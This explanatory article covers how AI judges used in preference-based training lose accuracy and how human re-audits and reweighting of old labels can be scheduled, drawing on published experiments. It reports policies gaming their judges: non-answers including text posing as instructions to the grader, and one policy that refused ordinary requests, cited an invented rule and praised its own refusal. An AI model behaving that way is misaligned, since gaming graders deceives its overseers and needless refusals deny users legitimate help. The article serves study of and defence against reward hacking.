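# Scheduling human re-audits of AI judges during preference-based training

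## What is a human re-audit of an AI judge, and why is one calibration not enough?

A human re-audit of an AI judge is a new round of human labelling, done while a language model is being trained, to re-estimate how often the judge agrees with people. An AI judge is a model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. Developers use these judges in preference-based training, which shifts a language model towards responses people prefer. They usually measure the judge's agreement with people once, on outputs from before training. Training then changes the outputs, so the measurement can become inaccurate.

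### How the judge enters training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is an AI judge that gives each response a numerical score. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Instead of fitting a reward model, many developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge.

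The policy is the language model being trained, and on-policy outputs are responses sampled from its current version. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from any model in the current family. The strict sense matters for an audit because a policy can change a good deal within one family.

Training uses AI judges because human labeling is expensive and slow. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on batches of 1,024, so their judges scored more than a million responses in a run of about five days. At Lambert's prices, human labels for that many responses would cost over $1 million,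 and AI labels under $13,000. For the same reason, most experiments on this problem use a gold judge, a stronger model or a test suite in place of people, and their results show how well a judge agrees with that substitute.

Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Averaging over a million scores reduces noise but not bias, so somebody has to check the judge's scores against human preferences.

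To check an AI judge, people label a sample of outputs, the judge scores the same sample, and the developer compares the two. The human-labelled sample is called the calibration set. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives an example from legal question answering. Human raters and an AI judge each marked GPT-4o's answers correct or incorrect, and they agreed on 88.3% of them. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. It rejected answers that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that the raters rejected in only 0.9%.

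On paper, that judge is strict and fairly safe, but training affects its two kinds of error very differently. When the judge wrongly rejects a type of answer, training makes that type rarer, so the error fades from the statistics, though some good answers are lost too. The 0.9% is the figure to worry about, because training makes a type of answer more common when the judge wrongly accepts it.

### Why the estimate moves when the judge does not

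In a hypothetical case, a judge agrees with people on 85% of ordinary answers but on only 55% of answers that make confident claims without support, which is little better than chance. Before training, 5% of the policy's answers contain such claims, so overall agreement is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 55% = 83.5%. If training raises that share to 50%, overall agreement falls to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 55% = 70%, even though the judge's weights, prompt and agreement rate on each type of answer are unchanged.

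The old calibration set is a poor guide to the new mix, even for a developer who expects the change. With 400 labelled outputs, the 83.5% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. But only about 20 of those outputs would contain unsupported claims, so the 55% would have a margin of about 22 points, and outputs with such claims later make up half of what the policy produces.

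In this example, agreement would have risen towards 85% if training had made unsupported claims rarer. But training is more likely to change the mix for the worse, because it raises the probability of whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model of the effect. Good outputs have a true value of 0 and bad ones a true value of −1. The judge scores good outputs correctly but gives bad ones a positive score γ. The starting policy produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. On samples from that policy, the judge's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², which is tiny when ε is tiny, so the judge looks accurate.

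Under the usual simplifying assumption, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β is how strongly training favors high scores. With ε = 1%, γ = 1 and β = 5, the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 60%. A calibration set of 100 outputs from the starting policy would have had a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs.

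Real blind spots can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against it can raise its score by apologizing, whether or not the apology helps the user.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. The correlation depends on both the judge and the policy, and so does an agreement rate. A claim that a judge is 83.5% accurate is therefore incomplete unless it names the policy whose outputs were judged.

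Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher judge score still means better outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard picture, drawn from work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the learned reward keeps climbing while true preference levels off and may then fall. Gao and colleagues measured the fall with a gold judge, not with people. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. A held-out test exposes an overfitted model because the model does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy still does well on new prompts when the same judge scores them, so more scores from that judge cannot reveal the problem, and the check has to come from outside the judge. A good result on a fixed test set is no guarantee either. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' agreement with a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b,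 on such a set did not reflect how well the judges worked in training.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far the policy has moved. If π is the current policy and ρ is the starting one, it is the average of log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x) over many responses y that π gives to prompts x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means the two policies produce the same distribution of outputs, and the figure grows as π puts more probability on responses that ρ would rarely have given. In the invented case, the rise from 5% to 50% in unsupported claims requires a KL divergence of at least 0.83 nats.

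In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned that a reward model trained on the starting policy's samples would face a large shift in its inputs once the policy had changed. They subtracted a multiple of the log ratio from the reward, partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. Many developers still apply such a penalty, though Liu and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their results. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, gathered new human preferences before each round of tuning because the policy changes during training.

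KL divergence is easy to track and needs no human labels, but it is seriously limited as an alarm because it measures only how far the policy has moved, not how well the judge handles the new outputs. A policy that went from using bulleted lists in 5% of answers to using them in 50% would have moved at least 0.83 nats. If the judge handles lists as well as paragraphs, its agreement with people would not have changed.

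### Four causes of a stale estimate

An old estimate can mislead because the policy has changed, the prompts have changed, a developer has replaced or re-prompted the judge, or the human standard has shifted. It helps to distinguish these four causes because they affect the labels already collected in different ways.

As training changes the policy, the old human labels remain correct for the outputs they describe, but the policy no longer produces outputs in the same proportions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training responses and its accuracy on the optimized policy's responses.

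Changing the prompts, for example by adding medical questions halfway through a run, has much the same effect without any training. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), several judges looked reasonably well calibrated when all subject areas were pooled, but pooling could hide substantial errors within single areas. In some of those areas, the reference labels came from automatic rules rather than people. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the reference verdicts on 76.9% of PandaLM, a broad set of comparisons, and 67.8% of LLMBar, a deliberately adversarial set.

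Replacing the judge voids its calibration even if the responses stay the same. The old accuracy figure is not a safe lower bound, even when the new judge is an upgrade. Yang and colleagues found that going from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8% but lowered it on PandaLM from 77.9% to 76.9%. This is the easiest of the four problems to fix. If the policy and prompts have not changed, the developer can reuse the old human labels and only has to run the new judge on the old calibration set.

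A shift in the human standard is the awkward case because it undermines the labels themselves. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that ratings are inconsistent than that they drift in one direction. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw nine practitioners revise their criteria as they graded model outputs, sometimes going back to change earlier grades, which the paper calls criteria drift. The study was small and qualitative, but it suggests that the causes can interact,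 because a policy that starts producing a new type of answer may also change what people look for.

A calibration set measures a judge against human labels rather than the truth. When those labels contain errors, the judge's estimated error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

### Re-audit, refresh and the decisions in between

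A re-audit collects human labels on current on-policy outputs to produce a new estimate of the judge's reliability, without changing the judge. A refresh changes the judge by retraining or re-prompting it with new labels. People often confuse the two because the same labels could be used for either, but a re-audit may well show that the judge doesn't need to change.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a procedure that separates checking a judge's calibration from refreshing it. They fit a conversion from judge scores to expected labels on a small labelled sample, then test it on a further small sample from each new policy or time period. They keep using the conversion if it passes, and otherwise either refit it or decline to report an absolute quality figure for that policy. Their labels came from GPT-5, not from people. *VERA* (2026) instead schedules refreshes,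 with its developers periodically retraining the judge on each new batch of verified examples.

A judge still needs an audit after a refresh, because retraining creates a new judge whose reliability nobody has measured yet. Testing it on the labels used to train it will overstate its reliability, so some labels have to stay out of the retraining. Touvron and colleagues held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test their reward models.

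Scheduling re-audits therefore involves deciding, among other things, which outputs people should label and how many. A random on-policy sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall agreement, but it can easily miss a rare type of output that the judge overrates and that training is about to make more common. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the drop that matters. About 100 random labels would usually be enough to detect the fall from 83.5% to 70%, but telling 83.5% from 80% takes around 500.

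The developer also has to decide whether each possible re-audit result will lead them to continue training, correct the judge's scores, refresh the judge, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop. It is best to decide this before the human labels come in, because a rising judge score always gives them a reason to continue.

Timing is also a constraint, because labels do not arrive on demand. Lambert describes contracts that deliver them in weekly batches over about six weeks, with specialist work such as mathematics booked weeks ahead. A five-day run like those of Liu and colleagues could start and finish between two deliveries.

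## How quickly do AI judges lose accuracy on the outputs of the model they train?

In published experiments, AI judges have begun to reward worse outputs after about 40 to a few hundred training steps, though one judge showed no sign of this over 100 steps. A step is one update of the policy, usually after the judge has scored between a few hundred and a thousand new responses. Nearly all of these experiments use a gold judge or an automatic answer checker in place of people, and only a few include even a small check of that substitute against people.

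Most studies of overoptimization track two average scores on a fixed set of test prompts, one from the training judge and one from the gold judge. Overoptimization shows up when the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's keeps rising. This decline is a late sign, because the gold judge's score falls only once the training judge's errors outweigh the policy's real gains.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

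Liu and colleagues report the longest runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges. Some judges gave a score straight away (non-reasoning judges), and others wrote out an analysis first (reasoning judges).

When the training judge was a non-reasoning model, its score climbed to the maximum of 9 for most policies. The gold judge's score also rose at first, but then fell for every policy, whatever the size of the training judge. A larger training judge delayed the fall and gave a higher peak. Liu and colleagues plot the two scores but don't state the step at which they diverge, so the exact length of the delay is unknown. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and one policy, they also tried KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1,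 and the gold score fell every time.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training judge's score again rose almost to 9, but this time the gold score rose too, slowly until somewhere around steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Based on these scores alone, the judges appeared to stay accurate for the whole run.

When the researchers read about 100 outputs from one policy, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, even after several attempts to warn it in its instructions. GPT-4.1, judging a public benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Because the training judge and the gold judge both missed the problem, comparing them did not reveal it, but a human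 re-audit of even 20 outputs would have.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge before policy training did not predict how well their policies would do by the gold judge's standard. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and on their scale reaches 100 when two judges agree perfectly. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and its policies did well. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had learned without seeing the gold judge's written reasoning scored 86.0, but its policies did not do well, like those trained with non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge also did not do well, although that judge had scoring guidelines for each prompt and scored 89.7.

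Policies also reached high training scores sooner, and overoptimization was more severe, when an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote analyses averaging 43 tokens (word fragments) rather than 200.

### Medical and science questions

The timing of a judge's accuracy loss is better established for training with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and the judge rewards a response according to the weighted share of criteria it meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 600 steps with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both gpt-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Qwen's answers to new questions.

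With the same policy model, judge and training method, the gold score peaked at similar times on medical and science questions, but then fell several times further on science. On medical questions, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score rose to 72% over the run, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

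Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the gold judge could not produce this shape, because it would move the whole curve up or down without bending it. They accept that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes. This happened to Liu and colleagues, and it made the policy look better than it was.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring the judge's error rate. They used a panel of three frontier models as their reference, and found that its members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

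With gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, then levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Before training, gpt-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% of both. The policy had 7 billion parameters, but policies with 14 and 32 billion showed the same rise in medicine.

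The starting figure matters as much as the rise. At the first check, 39% of the medical credits the policy had just gained were already wrong by the panel's standard. Yet the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, kept improving until step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A developer who waited for the HealthBench score to fall would have been rewarding mistakes for nearly all of the first 200 steps.

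Even the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, was reliable only for checking whether responses covered the points listed in the rubric. The policy trained with it covered more of those points than the original policy but did worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare the two policies' responses without a rubric, the models preferred the original policy.

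Accuracy can also fall after a long plateau. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers deliberately kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy, checked against known answers, eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

### Which errors a policy exploits first, and when

A judge may have dozens of blind spots, most of which do no harm in a given run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which ones would. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. The gold standard was a rule-based checker, which agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 responses.

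The researchers worked with 14 known kinds of non-answer that some judges accept. They include nearly empty responses, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and text posing as an instruction to the grader. For each kind they measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two by the number of responses per step gives what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded non-answers per step:

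exposure = responses per step × share of responses of that kind × judge's acceptance rate

If one type of non-answer makes up 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, then with 256 responses in each step its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 accepted non-answers per step.

The unmodified policy almost never produced non-answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers trained it to produce some. Before the main training, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with each kind of non-answer replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran 300 steps of training and tested 200 outputs every 10 steps. They counted a kind of non-answer as exploited once its share of the wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

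Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, all among the 21 that combined planted non-answers with hard problems. It did not occur in the 12 runs with planted non-answers on easy problems or in the three control runs with nothing planted. In every run with exploitation, the policy first exploited the non-answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which non-answer that would be in six of these runs, and the policy's own habits alone did so in two.

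Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. It started at roughly 281 steps divided by the exposure, which is near step 140 for an exposure of 2 and near step 70 for an exposure of 4. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds of non-answer, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions beforehand. They correctly predicted which kind the model would exploit in every run. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, somewhat earlier than the central predictions of 59 to 84 but within the predicted ranges.

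Hard problems matter because of how the training method, GRPO, turns scores into updates. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this case, and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. On easy problems, judges that could be fooled accepted 61% to 67% of all responses, so one more accepted response didn't stand out much. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23%, so an accepted non-answer was often the only success in its group and received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement.

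Overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation here. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and policies exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the planted non-answers far more often. The largest judge tested, with 35 billion parameters, was reliable on nearly everything else but accepted one kind of non-answer on 84.7% of problems.

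The first exploit did not always last. In three of the six runs with two planted kinds of exploit, the second kind began to rise sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. An audit done between the two rises would have been out of date within a few checks.

Because the researchers planted the non-answers, the onset steps don't show how soon a policy would start exploiting a judge on its own. In the unmodified policy, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every non-answer. At that exposure, the formula predicts onset after more than 10,000 steps. This is well outside the range the formula was fitted on, but it is consistent with the controls, which showed no onset in 300 steps. The relationship carries over better than the step counts do, so a judge's error becomes urgent in proportion to how often the policy triggers it.

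### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) provides the best evidence against the view that judges lose accuracy quickly. Its judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the judge. Over 100 training steps, it scored 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The true labels came from an answer key, so no human labelling was needed.

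The reported metric is expected calibration error, which measures how closely a judge's probabilities match the facts. The calculation sorts answers into ten bins by the probability the judge gave them, then takes the difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of answers that were correct. If a bin averages 0.8 and 70% of its answers are correct, the difference is 0.1. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and zero is perfect.

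The judge's error was 0.048 on the labelled answers used to adjust it and 0.074 on the policy's answers. A comparison judge, built on the same base model and adjusted with the same labels, had errors of 0.062 and 0.141. The main judge had an output layer trained for making decisions, while the comparison judge took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

Since 0.074 is an average over the whole run, a decline towards the end could go unnoticed. It is more useful that the main judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, so the judge was slightly too strict and did not become more lenient with training. The comparison judge was 9 to 13 points too strict throughout, which suggests that most of its error came from judging a new model's answers and was present from the start.

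Several things probably helped the judge stay calibrated. It was about 16 times the size of the policy. It also only had to decide whether a final answer was right, which leaves less room for persuasion than a question about quality. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the judge's scores gave little training signal. The run was also short. Liu and colleagues' longest runs scored about 48 times as many responses, and the gold scores in *Rubric Dropout* did not start to fall until step 200 or later. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a small KL penalty, but that is a weak explanation because such penalties did little for Liu and colleagues. The result comes from one policy and one random seed, so it shows that a judge can stay calibrated for 100 steps but not how common that is.

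The same judge did worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a separate 50-step experiment on problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and its calibration error rose to 0.11. Training did not cause this, because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. The adjustment had been based on problems of mixed difficulty and did not fit this harder set.

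### Judges facing newer models

A judge can lose accuracy even when no model is being trained against it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with three models, each fine-tuned as a judge using three training methods. The judges learned from pairs of answers by older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and were then tested on pairs from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair held one correct and one incorrect answer, so the gold standard was again an answer key.

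All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop could be because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to spot. But training the same judges on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on the same test by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least some of the loss came from outdated training data. Continuing to train the old judges on new answers, which the researchers tried with one of the three methods, also reduced the drop for all three models, for example from 5.5 points to 2.9.

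The judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. They did up to 10.2 points worse on unseen questions than on fresh answers to questions they had seen in training, and they did worse in 17 of 18 comparisons.

These losses are small compared with the collapses described earlier. The newer models had not been trained against these judges, so their answers were unfamiliar but had not been selected to fool them. A few points is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy a judge loses from ordinary changes in a model's outputs, and larger losses require optimization against the judge.

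### What sets the pace, and why steps don't measure it

How quickly a judge loses accuracy depends more on how often the policy produces outputs that exploit the judge's errors than on any other single factor. A common error is harmless if the policy never triggers it, while a rarer one can dominate a run if it affects something the policy already does regularly. Developers can estimate this exposure before training, at least for flaws they have thought to look for. The invented refusal rule in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been hard to anticipate.

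Optimization pressure determines how fast that exposure changes the model's behavior. More responses per step, a higher learning rate and harder prompts tend to speed up the change. The overoptimization law of Gao and colleagues also applies here, since it relates the loss to how far the policy has moved.

A stronger judge usually stays accurate for longer, as the contrast between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b shows. But average accuracy is a rough measure of strength for this purpose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that judges giving ratings from 0 to 10 trained better policies than judges giving true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although their judgments were not consistently more accurate. Stronger models supplied both the reference labels and the final scores. The task also matters, because the policy has fewer ways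 to raise the judge's score when it must give a single checkable answer than when it writes an essay or medical advice.

The number of training steps doesn't show how many responses the judge has scored. Sixty steps meant about 15,000 scored responses for Lyu and colleagues and about 61,000 for Liu and colleagues. If exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewarded errors, as the timing results suggest, quadrupling the batch size could make it start in about a quarter of the steps. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, since Lyu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed. A larger batch would also mean fewer updates for the same number of responses.

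Step counts are also misleading within a single run, because the changes are uneven. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 steps or more before their scores rose sharply, and in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs a new exploit appeared 10 steps after the previous one. If a developer switches to harder prompts at step 500, the judge's calibration can be wrong at step 501, even if it was accurate until then.

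## Can old human labels be reweighted instead of replaced?

Developers can reweight old human labels while the policy stays close to the one that produced the labelled outputs, but the labels lose most of their value within about one nat of KL divergence. Reweighting means counting some old labels more than others so that the labelled outputs match the current policy's mix of outputs. It takes no human time, which is an advantage when new labels take weeks to arrive. Reweighting has had its best results in retraining reward models, though the weights themselves seem to have contributed little. It has done badly at estimating how good a new policy's outputs are, which is closer to what a re-audit needs.

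### How importance weighting works

Suppose people labelled responses from an old policy, and a developer wants to know how often the judge agrees with people on responses from the current one. The importance weight of a labelled response is

w = probability of the response under the current policy ÷ its probability under the old policy

A response counts three times if the current policy is three times as likely to give it as the earlier policy was, and counts half if the current policy is half as likely to give it.

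A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To find the weight, the developer runs the old response through the old and current policies, adds up the log-probabilities that each gives to the tokens, subtracts the old total from the current one, and exponentiates the difference. Small differences per token compound quickly, so if the current policy gives every token of a 200-token response a probability 2% higher than before, the weight is 1.02 to the power of 200, or about 52.

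The new estimate of agreement is a weighted average:

agreement = sum of (w × a) ÷ sum of w

Here a is 1 if the judge and the person agreed on a response and 0 if they didn't. In the earlier hypothetical case, training raised the share of answers with unsupported claims from 5% to 50%. Of the 400 labelled answers, the 20 with such claims each get a weight of 50/5 = 10, and the other 380 each get 50/95 = 0.53. Each group then makes up half of the total weight, so the weighted agreement is the correct 70%, without any new labels.

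The same idea works for preferences between two responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' weights. The probability that a person prefers one response to the other cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the pair's weight.

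Reweighting old labels works only if people would still judge the same response to the same prompt as they did before, so it can't correct for a shift in the human standard. If the distribution of prompts changes, the weight needs another factor to account for that. But if the developer adds medical questions to a run that had none, no weight can help, because there are no old labels on medical answers to reweight.

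Finally, the old policy must have been able to produce anything the current one produces. Language models meet this condition in theory, since they give every response some probability above zero. But a response that the old policy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing won't be among 5,000 labelled outputs.

### Why the weights need the full text

Weights for full responses vary widely. Much steadier weights come from summarizing each response by its judge score or a few features, such as length, and weighting by how common each score or set of features is now compared with before. This method needs a stronger assumption, that people's average opinion of responses with a given score or set of features has not changed. Training can make this assumption false even if nobody changes their mind about any particular response.

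For example, suppose 5% of the old responses with a judge score of 8 contain unsupported claims. People approve of 30% of those and 80% of the rest, so they approve of 77.5% of all responses scoring 8. Training then raises the share with unsupported claims to 50% among responses with that score, and the true approval rate falls to 55%. If a score of 8 is as common as before, its score-based weight is 1, and the estimate stays at 77.5%. Full-text weights would have reflected the change, because the current policy gives the responses with unsupported claims a higher probability.

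Adding a feature for unsupported claims would fix this example, but only for a developer who already knew what the policy was exploiting.

### How many labels are left

Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that a set of unequally weighted labels is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ sum of w²

In the hypothetical case, the weights add up to 400 and their squares to about 2,105, so the effective sample size is 160,000/2,105, or about 76. The 400 old labels therefore give about as much precision as 76 fresh ones. The 95% margin of error on the 70% estimate is about 10 points, compared with 4.5 points for 400 fresh labels.

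Landesberg and Narayan also write the effective share of labels as 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This leads to a useful formula if the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance s² across the old policy's outputs. Importance weights average 1, which forces the mean of the log-weights to be −s²/2. The average squared weight is then e^(s²), so the effective share is e^(−s²). The KL divergence from the old policy to the current one is the average log-weight across the current policy's outputs, which works out at s²/2. Putting these together gives

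effective share of labels = exp(−2 × KL)

| KL divergence (nats) | Effective share | What 5,000 old labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 4,094 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 1,839 |
| 1 | 14% | 677 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 92 |
| 5 | 0.005% | less than 1 |

At 5 nats, a single fresh label would give the developer more information than the whole old set. Half of the current policy's outputs would have a log-weight above 5, but only about 4 of the 5,000 old outputs would.

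Real log-weights are not exactly normal, so the table gives only rough estimates. It uses the KL divergence for whole responses, so a developer who tracks KL per token has to multiply it by the response length. A small shift of 0.03 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 100 tokens, and by the formula, 5,000 labels would then have an effective sample size of about 12.

The effective sample size calculated from actual weights can look better than this, because it can never fall below 1 and depends only on the outputs that people labeled. If the old set contains none of the responses that should get enormous weights, the remaining weights may look fairly even.

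### Retraining a reward model on reweighted labels

The strongest case for reweighting is Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. Its starting point is that a reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly, so fitting it involves compromises. The best compromise for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for the current policy's responses, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not change that. The method therefore refits the reward model to the same labels with new weights:

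1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, label them, and fit a reward model.
2. Train the policy against that reward model on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Calculate a weight for every labelled pair, comparing the current policy with the starting one.
4. Refit the reward model to the old labels with these weights.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the parts of the training algorithm that depended on the old reward model, and return to step 2.

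Ackermann and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. A gold judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, provided the labels instead of people and also compared the finished policies' responses with reference responses. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of these comparisons after ordinary training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the new method, it won 71.4% using two reward models in succession and 73.6% using three. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% with ordinary training to 79.8% with three reward models. Gains on the chatbot task were smaller, about 3 or 4 points. In a separate summary experiment where GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

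These large gains required no new labels and little computing time. Calculating the weights took about 10 minutes and refitting the reward model took 42 minutes, while each stage of policy training took 169 minutes. Refitting more often than every 100,000 responses gave worse final policies. This result probably doesn't show how often a judge needs checking, because Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause was the reset in step 5, which left part of the training algorithm inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses.

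The language-model experiments, however, hardly used importance weights. To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. This makes the second reward model close to an ordinary refit on the same data. They also tried powers up to 0.03, which would turn one million into about 1.5, and found no clear trend. Only a toy problem with two-dimensional actions used the full weights. The method came close to the best possible policy there in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

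On the summary task, most of the gain appears to have come from changing the reference for the KL penalty. With one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method with two reward models won 68.6%. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. That leaves about 1 point for the reweighted reward model and the reset together, which could easily be chance, since results for this method varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the main experiment. Weakening the KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

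Their theory also explains why they flattened the weights. Their bound on the reward model's excess error is proportional to the largest possible weight, and the part they write out in full is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is 10, keeping that part as small as it would be with a largest weight of 1 takes 100 times as many labels.

### Adapting the reward model without weights

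Other methods adapt the reward model using unlabelled responses from the current policy instead of reweighting the old labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes one such method, DIAL. One part of the reward model, the critic, learns to distinguish the model's internal representations of labelled old responses from those of unlabelled new ones. The rest of the model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable while still predicting the old human preferences.

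Most of the work on DIAL concerns transfer between languages or types of text, but one experiment adapted the reward model after every pass of PPO training. The prompts were potentially harmful questions, and the true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. Over three seeds, policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury report this result only as curves. The task is also easy for such a method, since there are only two kinds of behaviour to tell apart.

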